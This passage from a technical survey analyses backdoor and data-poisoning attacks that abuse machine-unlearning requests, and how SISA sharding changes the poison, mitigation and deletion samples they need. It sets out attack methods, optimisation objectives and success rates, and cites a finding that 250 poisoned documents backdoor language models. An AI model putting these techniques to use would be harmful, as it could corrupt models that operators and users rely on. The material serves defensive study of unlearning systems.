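Since the assignment was random, the experiments should match the 9t column. The trigger attack on MNIST comes close. On GTSRB and CIFAR-10 the numbers equal 5t, but this must be a coincidence, because nobody directed the poison to particular shards. These numbers are probably lower than 9t because each base model needed less poison than the single model did.

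Random assignment can explain why the single-image attack on MNIST needed more than 9t poison samples. When t is only five, some of the nine shards receive too few. With 45 samples, a given shard receives at least five about 57 per cent of the time, and a majority of shards do in only about three runs out of four. With 60 samples, a majority receive enough in more than 99 per cent of runs.

On CIFAR-10, ten noisy copies spread randomly over nine shards would reach only about six of them, mostly with one or two copies each. One copy therefore seems enough to change a base model's answer, and five were probably more than the attack on a single model needed. All the numbers in the study are round, so the true minimums may be somewhat lower in other cases too.

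How easily an attacker could choose the shards depends on how the operator assigns samples to them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) discusses ensembles that assign each image according to the sum of its pixel values. An attacker could move an image to another shard by changing a few pixels, and some researchers have assumed that this is easy in general. Wang and Feizi instead multiply each pixel value by a random weight and add up the results. If the operator keeps the weights secret, the attacker cannot work out which shard an image will go to.

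### Why a smaller shard may need less poison

If a backdoor depends only on the number of poison samples, each shard needs the same number t whatever its size, and nine shards need 9t in total. If it depends only on the poison's share of the training data, t shrinks in proportion to the shard and the total stays the same. For the trigger attack on CIFAR-10 with nine shards, the total would be 2,700 poison samples in the first case and 300 in the second. The attack used 1,500, roughly halfway between.

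Dividing the totals by the number of shards gives the average amount of poison per base model. On CIFAR-10 this average fell by 44 per cent, from 300 at one shard to 233, 200, 171 and then 167 at nine, while the poison's share of the training data rose from 0.6 to 2.9 per cent. The average also fell by 44 per cent on GTSRB, by a third on Fashion-MNIST, and by only 11 per cent on MNIST.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that base models need about as much poison as a model trained on all the data because they generalise about as well. This explanation fits MNIST, where sharding barely lowered accuracy, but it fits GTSRB less well, because accuracy there fell by only 1.52 points while the poison needed per base model fell by almost half. A smaller shard also has fewer clean samples to counteract the poison, which may partly explain why less poison was needed.

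Research on ordinary poisoning supports both rules in different settings. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In every model, 250 poisoned documents were enough to cause gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the same were true of shards, each would need the full t.

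*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), which studied models that learn which inputs belong together, also supports the rule based on number. It found that shrinking the training set barely changed how well a fixed number of poison samples worked. But *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) tested attacks on image classifiers with the poison fixed at 1 per cent of the data, and found no consistent trend in success as the size of the training set changed. If only the number mattered, the attacks should have been weaker in the smaller sets, which contained fewer poison samples.

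Wang and Feizi provide the closest comparison, because they trained ensembles on separate shards and kept the total amount of poison fixed. Their ensembles had up to 16 base models, trained on 1.28 million ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Their attacker never asks for deletions, but the results still apply here because exact unlearning leaves an ordinary poisoned ensemble, as the previous section explained.

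The attack put a black square in the middle of some images and changed their labels. With a large square and 32 poisoned images, it succeeded on 70.27 per cent of inputs against a single model, 50.64 per cent against nine base models and 22.51 per cent against 16. With 384 poisoned images, it succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time against every ensemble. With a single-pixel trigger and 1,281 poisoned images, it succeeded 67.36 per cent of the time against one model but only 0.96 per cent against nine.

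Wang and Feizi attribute this protection to what they call poisoning overfitting. A base model trained on only a few poison samples may memorise them without learning to respond to the trigger on new images, even if poison makes up the same share of its shard as of the full data set. The effect was strongest for the subtle trigger. A conspicuous trigger needs so few samples that each of the nine shards may still contain enough.

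The vote may also reduce the poison needed per base model. Suppose each of nine base models independently responds to the trigger 62 per cent of the time. The attacker's label then wins a majority about 77 per cent of the time, which is close to the final success rate on a single CIFAR-10 model. Each base model can therefore have a weaker backdoor than a single model would need. Real base models are not independent, so the true effect is probably smaller.

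With ten classes, the attacker may not need a majority. If four base models choose the attacker's label, three choose the correct one and two choose something else, the attacker wins with four of nine votes. This is more likely on a difficult task such as CIFAR-10, where weaker base models disagree more often.

Voting can also help hide the poison. If a shard is randomly assigned poison but too few mitigation samples, its base model gives the wrong answer before any deletion. The other base models outvote it, and an operator who tests only the ensemble's final answer will not notice.

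### The cost in accuracy

Zhang and colleagues suggest that sharding could defend against backdoors if the operator chooses the number of shards carefully. More shards make the attack harder, but they also make the ensemble less accurate and increase the storage it needs.

On MNIST, sharding seems worth the lost accuracy. Going from one shard to nine lowered accuracy by 0.92 points and raised the number of samples the attacker had to plant for the trigger attack from 200 to 1,500. Accuracy fell by 1.29 points on Fashion-MNIST and 1.52 on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10 it fell by 8.85 points, from 87.21 to 78.36 per cent, so the ensemble made about 70 per cent more errors than the single model. The operator has to accept this lower accuracy even if nobody attacks.

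The cause is probably the number of images per class in each shard, which Bourtoule and colleagues identify as the main influence on accuracy. With nine shards, each CIFAR-10 base model has about 560 clean images per class. Bourtoule and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than five points even on simple tasks when they used more than 20 shards.

Sharding also lowers accuracy with a newer network. S K and colleagues tested ten-shard SISA with ResNet-18 and deleted one class from CIFAR-10. The ensemble's accuracy was 82.3 per cent, compared with about 93.4 per cent for a single retrained model. On CIFAR-100, which is the same size but has 100 classes, each of the ten shards had about 50 images per class, and the ensemble's accuracy was about 21 per cent.

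As the first section noted, starting from a model already trained on other data reduces the loss. Zhang and colleagues did not test BAU on such models, and it might need more or less poison there than on models trained from scratch.

### Slicing has little effect

To test slicing, Zhang and colleagues kept all the data in one shard and divided it into three, five, seven or nine slices. Accuracy fell by only 0.37 per cent on average. For each attack, the number of poison samples stayed the same on three of the four data sets. The trigger attack needed ten more on Fashion-MNIST, and the single-image attack needed five more on GTSRB.

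The number of mitigation samples grew more, rising by an average of 26.7 per cent for the trigger attack and 112.5 per cent for the single-image attack between one slice and nine. The order of training may explain this. Each stage adds a slice, so poison in an early slice can affect the model for several stages before mitigation samples in later slices counteract it. For the single-image attack, doubling the number means adding only 10 or 15 images.

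Sharding has a larger effect than slicing because it permanently separates the planted samples, while slicing only delays when some of them enter training.

### Larger ensembles and other data

The experiments varied the number of shards with one slice and the number of slices with one shard. None combined multiple shards with multiple slices, which an operator using the full SISA scheme would do. In a combined system, the attacker might need extra mitigation samples to account for both sharding and slicing.

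The images were at most 32 pixels wide, and no ensemble had more than nine base models. Extending the linear trend for CIFAR-10 to 20 shards gives 3,150 poison samples for the trigger attack, more than 6 per cent of the clean training set. That estimate may be too high, because each base model would have only about 2,500 clean images and the number of poison samples needed per base model was still falling slightly at nine shards.

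## Optimised samples and later backdoor attacks

BAU uses simple samples. The poison samples carry a fixed square, and the samples that hide the poison carry a brighter one. Several later attacks use computation to design or select their samples. This might let an attacker succeed with fewer samples, which would offset some of the extra poison that sharding requires. Three papers tested such attacks on an ensemble of known size, and only one of them varied the number of shards.

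Exact unlearning of the mitigation samples leaves an ordinary poisoned ensemble. An attacker who optimises the mitigation samples can therefore plant and delete fewer of them, but still needs the same number of poison samples. To use fewer poison samples, the attacker needs a more effective trigger.

### How UBA-Inf makes its mitigation samples

*UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) adds optimised mitigation samples to existing backdoors. The attacker picks a trigger and makes the poison in the usual way. Each mitigation sample starts as an image from another class, with the trigger added and the correct label kept. The attacker then changes its pixels, by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, so that it suppresses the backdoor more strongly.

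An influence function supplies the direction of these changes. It estimates how a small change to one training sample would alter the trained model's loss on another sample, without retraining the model:

I(z, z′) = −∇_θ ℓ(z′, θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇_x ∇_θ ℓ(z, θ)

Here z is the training sample, x its pixels, z′ the other sample, ℓ the loss and θ the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, averaged over the training data. The last factor measures how each pixel of z affects the gradient that z contributes to training. Multiplying by −H⁻¹ converts this into a shift in the trained parameters, and the first factor converts the shift into a change in the loss on z′.

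In UBA-Inf, z is a mitigation sample and z′ is a poison sample. A higher loss on the poison sample means that the model is less likely to output the attacker's label, so the attacker changes each pixel of the mitigation sample in the direction that raises this loss, averaged over all the poison samples. In each of eight rounds, the attacker takes 40 small steps and then fine-tunes the model on the new samples. The theory behind influence functions assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and use only the sign of the estimate for each pixel.

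The attacker cannot see the operator's model, so they calculate the influence on a surrogate model of their own. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues used a public network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on a tenth of the training set. The attacker therefore needs to know less about the model than gradient matching requires, but needs much more data than BAU does.

### UBA-Inf on three and five shards

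Huang and colleagues tested full retraining, SISA with three and five shards, and three approximate methods. They used four triggers: a small patch, a pattern blended over the whole image, and two "clean-label" triggers (a patch and a set of stripes). With clean-label triggers, the attacker poisons only images of the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, they planted more samples as the number of shards grew. The table lists poison samples first and mitigation samples second, as percentages of the training set.

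| Trigger | S = 1 | S = 3 | S = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.2 / 0.4 | 1.2 / 0.6 | 2.0 / 1.0 |
| Blended pattern | 0.5 / 1.0 | 1.2 / 2.4 | 2.0 / 4.0 |
| Clean-label patch | 6.0 / 1.0 | 6.0 / 1.8 | 10.0 / 3.0 |
| Clean-label stripes | 1.2 / 0.4 | 1.2 / 0.4 | 3.0 / 1.0 |

Going from one shard to five roughly doubled the total number of poison images needed for the two patches and quadrupled it for the blended pattern. With five shards, the clean-label patch needed 5,000 poison images, as many as CIFAR-10 has in the target class.

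With the ordinary patch and five shards, UBA-Inf's success rate rose from 17.01 per cent before the deletion to 99.94 per cent after it, while accuracy stayed near 88.7 per cent. The attack used 1,000 poison and 500 mitigation samples, only slightly fewer than the 1,000 and 600 that Zhang and colleagues used for BAU with five shards. BAU's success rate was lower, at about 78 per cent on a single CIFAR-10 model, but the networks and patches also differed, so it is hard to attribute UBA-Inf's higher success rate to the optimisation.

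On the other three data sets, Huang and colleagues used the same number of planted samples for one, three and five shards. This might suggest that sharding cost the attacker nothing, but the success rates after deletion show otherwise. In ten of the twelve combinations of trigger and data set, the attack worked against a single model. In three of those ten, success stayed above 99 per cent throughout. In the other seven it was lower with five shards than with one:

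| Data set and trigger | S = 1 | S = 3 | S = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean-label patch | 99.31% | 73.50% | 54.03% |
| MNIST, clean-label stripes | 99.68% | 65.35% | 34.66% |
| GTSRB, blended pattern | 96.35% | 88.86% | 83.24% |
| GTSRB, clean-label stripes | 79.04% | 72.30% | 69.58% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, patch | 92.26% | 87.73% | 82.47% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, blended pattern | 90.03% | 82.27% | 85.21% |
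| Tiny-ImageNet, clean-label stripes | 90.72% | 79.66% | 79.23% |

These results show how an attacker with a fixed number of samples fares as the number of shards grows, which BAU's experiments could not show. Where success stayed near 100 per cent, the attacker had probably planted more samples than a single model required. On MNIST, for example, the patch attack used 240 poison samples against one model, while BAU needed only 50.

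GTSRB is the only data set where UBA-Inf used far fewer samples than BAU, with 413 in total for five shards against 3,000. Optimisation probably explains little of this difference. When Huang and colleagues ran their own version of BAU on a single GTSRB model with the same 413 samples, it succeeded 28.44 per cent of the time before the deletion and 99.63 per cent after. Zhang and colleagues had used 900 samples for a single model, so the different network and trigger already reduced the number of samples the attack needed.

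That comparison covered only single models. After full retraining, UBA-Inf and BAU had almost the same success rate on most data sets, as the argument about exact unlearning predicts. Optimisation helped before the deletion, when UBA-Inf hid the backdoor better, with a success rate of 21.94 per cent on CIFAR-10 against 36.71 per cent for BAU. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because the re-created BAU performed much worse than the original. On MNIST it failed to hide the backdoor, with a success rate of 90.14 per cent before the deletion, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported 4.84 per cent.

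### One surrogate and many base models

Influence estimates should in theory work less well on a sharded ensemble, because the formula depends on θ and H, and every base model has its own values of both. A pixel change that suppresses the backdoor in the surrogate could strengthen it in one of the base models. Using only the sign of the estimate doesn't prevent this, since it protects the attacker only from errors in the estimate's size.

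The surrogate also trains on all the planted samples together, whereas the ensemble splits them between shards. An attacker who doesn't know which samples go to which shard cannot build a matching surrogate for each shard.

The experiments give only weak signs of such a problem. For the ordinary patch on CIFAR-10, the attacker needed one mitigation sample for every three poison samples against a single model, and one for every two against five shards. The ratio did not change for the blended pattern or the clean-label stripes. Huang and colleagues also tried three surrogate architectures against three target architectures, using single models and an approximate unlearning method. The attack's success rate was between 16 and 28 per cent before the deletion and between 75 and 90 per cent after it, so mismatched architectures did little to weaken the attack. The study did not compare optimised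 and ordinary mitigation samples on the same ensemble while varying the number of shards, which would be a direct test.

### Choosing which samples to delete

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, optimise the deletion request. In one version of their attack, the attacker plants no poison and asks the operator to delete some of the clean data they contributed. The attacker searches for a set of samples to delete and a trigger that together minimise

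α · L_clean + β · L_trigger + γ · k

L_clean is the unlearned model's loss on ordinary images, L_trigger is its loss on images with the trigger and the attacker's label, and k is the number of deleted samples. The weights α, β and γ balance the three aims. Gradient methods cannot handle the yes-or-no choice of whether to delete a sample, so the attacker gives each sample a score between 0 and 1, optimises the scores and deletes the samples that score above 0.5.

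The attacker needs the model's parameters, or enough queries to train an imitation of the model, and must have contributed a large part of the training set. An attacker who had contributed 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 deleted 2.1 per cent of the training data and reached a success rate of 72.3 per cent, while accuracy fell from 91.0 to 87.1 per cent. When Liu, Wang and colleagues deleted random samples and used a random trigger, the attack succeeded 1.8 per cent of the time. This comparison does not separate the effect of the deletion from that of the trigger, since an optimised trigger can sometimes fool an untampered model. The results are also limited to single models and an approximate unlearning method.

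They did not test this version on SISA, where it would probably be much weaker. Their first-order unlearning method changes the parameters to increase the loss on the deleted samples, so the attacker can steer the model by choosing what to delete. SISA's exact unlearning does not give the attacker this control, because the attacker can influence the retrained model only through the absence of those samples.

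In the other version, the attacker starts by poisoning the training data, adding a faint trigger to images of the target class without changing their labels. They later request the deletion of other samples of their own to strengthen the backdoor. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this on a SISA ensemble with five shards trained on CIFAR-10. The 1,500 poisoned images made up 3 per cent of the data, and the attacker targeted two, three or four shards. The attacker knew which shards held their data and had access to those base models. For each model, they fine-tuned a copy on their own samples, measured how each sample affected the attack, and requested the deletion of those whose removal would strengthen it.

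The attack beat random deletion in every case, but the paper shows the success rates only in a bar chart. With two shards, the attacker controls at most two of five votes and can succeed only if the other three base models disagree. The attack also seems to need more poison samples than BAU, which used 1,000 for the same number of shards. The fainter trigger and unchanged labels may explain part of the difference. Against single models, the same attack used poison rates of only 0.5 to 1 per cent.

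### Adding noise instead of optimising

In *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025), by contrast, the attacker needs no surrogate, extra data or access to the model. The mitigation samples are images with the trigger, a little random noise and their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, averaged over four triggers, these samples reduced the attack's success rate from 99.06 to 17.89 per cent, and deleting them raised it to 99.31 per cent.

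The mitigation samples probably suppress the backdoor mainly through their correct labels. When Alam and colleagues reduced the noise a hundredfold, the success rate before the deletion rose only from 17.70 to 20.55 per cent. The method is simple, but it needs five mitigation samples for each poison sample. On CIFAR-10, the attacker adds 500 poison and 2,500 mitigation samples to the 50,000 clean training samples for a patch trigger, and 5,000 and 25,000 for a trigger that warps the image.

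UBA-Inf hid its patch about as well on a single CIFAR-10 model with one mitigation sample for every three poison samples, which suggests that optimisation can make many mitigation samples unnecessary. But BAU used the same ratio without optimisation and reported a success rate of only 0.45 per cent before the deletion, so a brighter trigger may reduce the number needed just as well.

Alam and colleagues used what they call a naive version of SISA and did not report the number of shards. Their results are best read as applying to a single retrained model.

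### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025), in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, describe an attack that uses no mitigation samples. The attacker plants a weak signal across several classes, then strengthens it by having clean samples deleted. They tested the attack on single models with approximate unlearning.

*Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* introduces DDPA, an attack that does not fix its target in advance. It looks for points in the space of possible parameters where the loss is approximately convex. It then fits a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional equivalent of an equilateral triangle, to cover as much of that space as possible. In a sharded ensemble, each base model has its own parameters, so an attacker would probably have to repeat this process for enough models to change the outcome of the vote. This is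 an inference from how SISA works, not an experimental result.

*BadFU* (2025) applies the idea to federated learning, where many participants train one shared model and there is no vote. *UBA-ORL* (2026) applies it to systems that learn to act from records of past decisions. In *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the attacker instead uses a working backdoor first, then has some of the poison deleted to remove the evidence. In a sharded ensemble, that attacker would only need to make the backdoor lose the vote for it to disappear from the final predictions, but an investigator could still find it in individual base models.

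*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* reports the most recent test on an ensemble. The attacker simulates training and unlearning on a surrogate model to train two neural networks, one that makes a trigger for each image and one that makes the mitigation samples. All planted images keep their correct labels. The paper compares this attack with three others: UBA-Inf, the attack by Arazzi and colleagues, and Sleeper Agent, an ordinary backdoor, with noisy mitigation samples added. The table gives the success rates under SISA with two shards. ImageNet-10 is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

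| Attack | CIFAR-10, before → after | ImageNet-10, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Two generator networks | 8.91% → 89.01% | 10.67% → 80.30% |
| UBA-Inf | 14.69% → 89.32% | 17.22% → 84.81% |
| Clean unlearning, original version | 14.28% → 83.49% | 30.25% → 65.67% |
| Sleeper Agent with noise | 37.63% → 99.40% | 36.23% → 85.83% |

The new attack hid its backdoor best, but Sleeper Agent with plain noise had the highest success rate after deletion. This fits UBA-Inf, where optimisation mainly improved concealment. Two shards are too few to show how the number of samples would grow in a larger ensemble.

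On CIFAR-10, the attacker planted 500 poison and 1,500 mitigation samples, and the attack's success rate was near 89 per cent after only 250 of the mitigation samples were deleted. Under exact unlearning, the retrained ensemble should behave like one trained from the start with 1,250 mitigation samples. In the paper's single-model tests, the success rate before any deletion was 21.84 per cent with 1,000 mitigation samples and 12.67 per cent with 1,500, so the much higher rate here is surprising. The 250 deleted samples may have suppressed the backdoor far more than the others did, or the retraining may have kept some effect of the earlier model. If so few deletions are enough, the attack would be much harder to notice than BAU, which needed nearly all of its mitigation samples deleted.

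## Requests for clean, duplicated or non-existent data

Most of the attacks described so far depend on poisoned data planted before training. An attacker can also do harm without poison, by requesting the deletion of data that was never in the training set, genuine samples whose removal does unusual damage, or copies of another person's data. Such requests can ruin a model that uses approximate unlearning, but researchers have rarely tested them on ensembles that unlearn exactly by retraining.

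### Images the model never trained on

Some approximate methods calculate changes to the model from the files the requester sends. In gradient ascent, for example, the operator adjusts the parameters to increase the model's loss on the submitted images. *Unlearn and Burn* shows how an attacker can abuse this by sending images that differ slightly from the training images.

The attacker starts with genuine training images and changes their pixels to maximise

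g(X) = L_keep(U(f, X))

Here X is the set of altered images, f is the trained model, U is the unlearning procedure, and L_keep is the unlearned model's loss on the data that nobody asked to delete. At each step, the attacker simulates the unlearning, works out how each pixel affects L_keep, and changes the pixel to increase that loss. Gradient ascent consists of gradient steps, so the attacker has to calculate a gradient through other gradients, which standard software can do.

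An attacker who cannot see the parameters can estimate the direction by adding random noise Δ to the images, subtracting it from another copy, and comparing the results:

∇g(X) ≈ ½ · [g(X + Δ) − g(X − Δ)] · Δ

This still gives the attacker generous access, because each value of g is the loss after a trial unlearning.

The experiments used single models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with requests of 10 to 100 images. When the attacker knew the parameters, the most damaging requests cut test accuracy to 3.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 per cent on ImageNet. Requests of only ten images lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 80 percentage points. For attackers who could not see the parameters, the paper's abstract reports an accuracy of 8.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, but the largest drop in its detailed results is 38 points, which would leave accuracy near 50 per cent.

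A SISA ensemble handles the same request differently, because the operator has to find a sample in its shard before deleting it. If an image is in no shard, the operator has nothing to retrain, and every base model votes as before. This follows from how SISA works, but *Unlearn and Burn* tested only gradient ascent and two variants of it.

The protection comes from retraining on stored data, since an unlearning method can be exact for genuine samples and still fail on altered ones. *Unlearn and Burn* proves this for a simple linear model, whose parameters are the sum of its training samples, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1:

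h = Σ yᵢxᵢ

To delete a genuine sample, the operator subtracts y·x, which gives exactly the model that training without it would have produced. The attacker instead submits x + εy·h/‖h‖, a copy shifted by a small distance ε, where h is the original model. After m such requests, the operator has also subtracted (εm/‖h‖)·h, a multiple of the original model. Once m reaches roughly √n/ε, where n is the number of training samples, the model misclassifies every remaining training sample.

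An operator who divided the data into shards but used gradient ascent within each shard would have the same weakness. The attacker could ruin a base model with a single request, although this would affect only one vote in an ensemble of nine.

### Altered copies of real samples

*A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar attack on cloud services. The service holds the model and some test data but not the training data, so users must upload the samples they want it to unlearn. An attacker can alter these samples to cause over-unlearning, in which the model loses more than it would from an honest request.

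The attacker sees only the model's output probabilities. One method blends each sample with an image from another class, so that unlearning the sample also damages that class. The other method changes the sample's pixels to push it towards the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to another. Hu and colleagues argue that samples near this boundary carry more information about the model's decisions. They kept the changes too small to notice easily, but allowed the attacker up to 2,000 of the 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 class.

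They tested two approximate methods and left out exact unlearning because it needs the training data. For the same reason, the service they describe could not run SISA. An operator who did have the training data would find the stored original, remove it and retrain. The altered pixels would have no effect, and the ensemble would end up the same as after an honest request for that sample.

### Checking that a request is genuine

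An operator who uses approximate unlearning could compare each submitted file with a record of the training data. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, changes completely if a single pixel changes. Comparing hashes would therefore catch altered images, but it would also reject requests from honest users who had saved their photograph again at a different quality.

*Unlearn and Burn* tested six more tolerant checks. Four used perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when an image changes slightly. The fifth used LPIPS, a neural network measure of how similar two images look, and the sixth compared pixels directly. Each check rejected any image too far from the stored originals. To represent honest requests, the experimenters compressed genuine images as JPEG files of varying quality.

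AUROC measures how well each check separated malicious from honest requests, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Most checks scored above 0.7 when the attacker could alter the images freely. When the attacker kept the changes small, many scores fell well below 0.5, because the malicious images were closer to the originals than the compressed copies in honest requests were. LPIPS, which had been one of the most effective checks, became the weakest. None of the six checks could filter out these malicious requests without also rejecting many honest ones.

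The paper also suggests finding the stored image closest to the submitted file and unlearning that image instead. This keeps altered pixels out of the calculation, as a SISA lookup does. The operator should search only the data the requester contributed, or an attacker could have someone else's record deleted. The attacker can still choose which of their own samples to withdraw.

### Genuine samples chosen to lower accuracy

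The choice of which records to delete matters a great deal under gradient ascent. *Unlearn and Burn* reports a test of 3,000 random sets of ten genuine CIFAR-10 images. The most damaging set raised the error on the remaining training data to 30.9 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for a normal set. In a similar test of exact unlearning, with 500 random sets of each size, larger requests made the model only slightly more vulnerable. However, picking the worst of 500 random sets is a weak attack, and a more efficient search might do more damage.

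Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, compared approximate unlearning with retraining from scratch on requests to delete 25 images. On MNIST, they deleted the 25 images with what they call the worst logits (logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). After an approximate method based on influence functions, the model's average accuracy was 10.89 per cent. After retraining, it was 98.72 per cent, 0.3 points lower than before the deletion.

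Jasiorski and colleagues also tested SISA, with three shards of five slices each, by deleting between 5 and 30 per cent of the data at random. A single retrained model lost almost no accuracy even at 30 per cent, but the ensemble's accuracy fell steadily as the deletions increased, probably because each base model started with only a third of the data. They conclude that exact unlearning resists an attacker who knows nothing about the training data, but that its resistance to stronger attackers is hard to assess.

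Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence*, describe an attacker who contributes unusually informative samples and later withdraws them. The attacker makes each set of synthetic images M from a larger set of real images T by minimising

‖ (1/|T|) Σ φ(x) − (1/|M|) Σ φ(m) ‖²

where x is a real image, m is a synthetic one, and φ is a neural network that extracts features from an image. The attacker averages this over many versions of φ, so that a few synthetic images match the average features of thousands of real ones. For CIFAR-10, 100 images were enough, or 0.2 per cent of the training set.

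These images pass a hash check because the attacker asks to delete exactly the images they contributed. They look harmless because they help the model to learn, and none of the five poison detectors that Ma and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 caught them. Four approximate methods left accuracy between 10.25 and 69.79 per cent after unlearning the 100 images, compared with between 86.01 and 89.58 per cent after unlearning ordinary images.

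The study did not test SISA, but one of its control experiments suggests that the attack would fail against it. A model scored 89.72 per cent when trained without the informative images and 89.52 per cent when trained with them. Exact unlearning should reproduce the model trained without them, so the attacker would gain nothing. These synthetic images summarise information that the real images also contain, so a retrained model can learn it from the real ones. With nine shards, each base model would lose about 11 synthetic images and keep more than 5,000 real ones.

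### Genuine samples chosen to change one prediction

An attacker may be able to change the prediction for one input without lowering overall accuracy. Zhao, Qian and colleagues tested this on SISA and four approximate methods in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* (NeurIPS 2023). In their static attack, the attacker sends all the deletion requests at once. The attacker knows the model's parameters and has access to part of the training set. They search that part for the samples whose deletion would do most to make the model give a target input a chosen wrong label. The search scores samples the same way as the attack without poison by Liu, Wang and colleagues.

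The table compares the attack's success rates when Zhao and colleagues deleted random samples with those when they deleted samples chosen by their search. The Diabetes dataset contains 70,692 responses to a health survey.

| Unlearning method | Diabetes, random → chosen | CIFAR-10, random → chosen |
|---|---|---|
| SISA | 47% → 74% | 13% → 67% |
| First-order | 4% → 100% | 8% → 80% |
| Second-order | 6% → 100% | 10% → 82% |
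| Unrolling SGD | 4% → 100% | 6% → 78% |
| Amnesiac | 8% → 98% | 4% → 74% |

On CIFAR-10, SISA gave only slightly more protection than the approximate methods. This result is the best evidence that deleting clean samples can change the output of an ensemble that retrains exactly. But the paper's main text does not give the number of shards or deletions in this test, so readers can't tell from it how many base models changed their votes or how unusual the requests would look.

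The result for Diabetes is harder to interpret, because random deletions succeeded 47 per cent of the time. Retraining a base model can change its prediction for a borderline input regardless of which samples are removed, and the ensemble's vote may have been close to a tie on many of the targets. A comparison with an ensemble retrained on unchanged data would separate this effect from that of the deletions.

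In the sequential attack, the attacker owns no training data and tampers with other people's requests as they arrive. They can make small changes to new samples, or turn a deletion into a modification so that an altered copy stays in the training set. A learned policy decides which requests to change to bring the model's parameters closer to a target model's. In tests with 300 requests, the distance between the two sets of parameters fell steadily.

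These tests used first-order unlearning, which is approximate. In a sharded ensemble, the attacker would need a target for each base model they wanted to control, and each altered sample would affect only one of them. They would also need to intercept requests between the user and the operator, which an ordinary contributor cannot do. If they managed it, exact retraining would not protect the ensemble, because the operator would retrain on data the attacker had altered.

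### Copies in different shards

*Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who copies another person's samples, adds the copies to the training set and later has them deleted. The originals stay in the data, so the model still behaves as if it had trained on the deleted copies. The attacker can then accuse the operator of ignoring the deletion request.

Ye and colleagues added a trigger to both the originals and the copies to measure what remained after deletion. When they deleted 600 copies from CIFAR-10 and retrained a single model from scratch, the trigger still worked on 99.96 per cent of the deleted images, compared with 99.98 per cent before. The operator had carried out the request correctly, because the new model was trained without the copies.

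An operator can search for exact duplicates, so the attacker can also make near-duplicates with a neural network that alters each image as much as possible while keeping its features almost unchanged. These images got past a filter that compared features, despite that similarity.

The study did not test SISA, but the effect of sharding can be inferred from where the copies are. With nine shards and random assignment, a sample and its copy are in different shards eight times out of nine, so two base models train on the same content. When the operator deletes the copy, one of them is retrained without it and the other is unchanged. An outsider who tests the ensemble for traces of that content may find a weaker signal, because at most one vote in nine still depends on it directly. If the sample and its copy are in the same shard, the base model is retrained on the original, just as a single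 model would be.

Copying a large group of samples reduces this dilution. If 600 originals with a trigger were spread evenly over nine shards, each shard would hold about 67, and all of them would remain after the copies were deleted. Every base model could still learn the trigger if 67 samples were enough. BAU's trigger needed an average of 167 samples per base model on CIFAR-10, also with nine shards, but a more conspicuous trigger might need fewer.

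Duplicates also make it harder to decide what to delete. If the operator removes every matching record, the attacker can have another person's data deleted without that person's consent. If the operator removes only the requester's record, a copy of an honest requester's data may remain in another shard. An operator could keep exact copies in the same shard by assigning samples according to their content, but near-duplicates could still end up in different shards.

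### One per cent at random or in one place

The effect of a deletion request on the vote depends on where the deleted samples are. Suppose an ensemble has nine shards of 5,000 images, with 500 images from each of ten classes in every shard. A request to delete 1 per cent of the data covers 450 images.

| Where the 450 images are | Base models retrained | Loss in each affected shard | Votes that can change |
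|---|---|---|---|
| Spread at random | 9 | About 50 images, 5 per class | Any of the nine |
| One class, spread over all shards | 9 | About 50 of the 500 images in that class | Any of the nine, mainly on that class |
| One shard, spread over all classes | 1 | 450 images, 45 per class | One |
| One class in one shard | 1 | 450 of the 500 images in that class | One, mainly on that class |

Suppose six base models label a photograph as a truck and three label it as a car. As in the lending example, deletions in a single shard cannot change this result, even if the affected base model has lost nine tenths of its truck images. A single changed vote can alter the result only when the vote gap is one, or when it is two and the operator's tie-breaking rule favours the other label.

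Random deletions can change any of the votes, but each base model loses only 1 per cent of its data, so few votes should change. Deleting trucks from every shard is more likely to change the answer for this photograph. Each base model loses a tenth of its truck images, which could change several votes from "truck" to "car", and two such changes are enough.

A theorem by Zhao and colleagues gives a rough idea of how far the parameters can move. If deleting k of n samples leaves the best parameters at θ′ instead of θ, then

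‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ 2Lk / (Mn)

where L limits how steeply the loss can change and M measures how strongly it curves. With 50 deletions in every shard, the limit is 0.02 L/M for each of the nine base models. With all 450 in one shard, it is 0.18 L/M for that model and zero for the others. The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep neural networks don't have, and it counts deletions without regard to their class.

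Concentrating deletions in one class may do little unless the attacker also chooses the samples carefully. Zhao and colleagues used approximate unlearning methods to delete 1 to 5 per cent of CIFAR-10, all from a single class. Deleting random samples from the class barely affected the attack's success rate, but deleting samples selected by their search raised it substantially.

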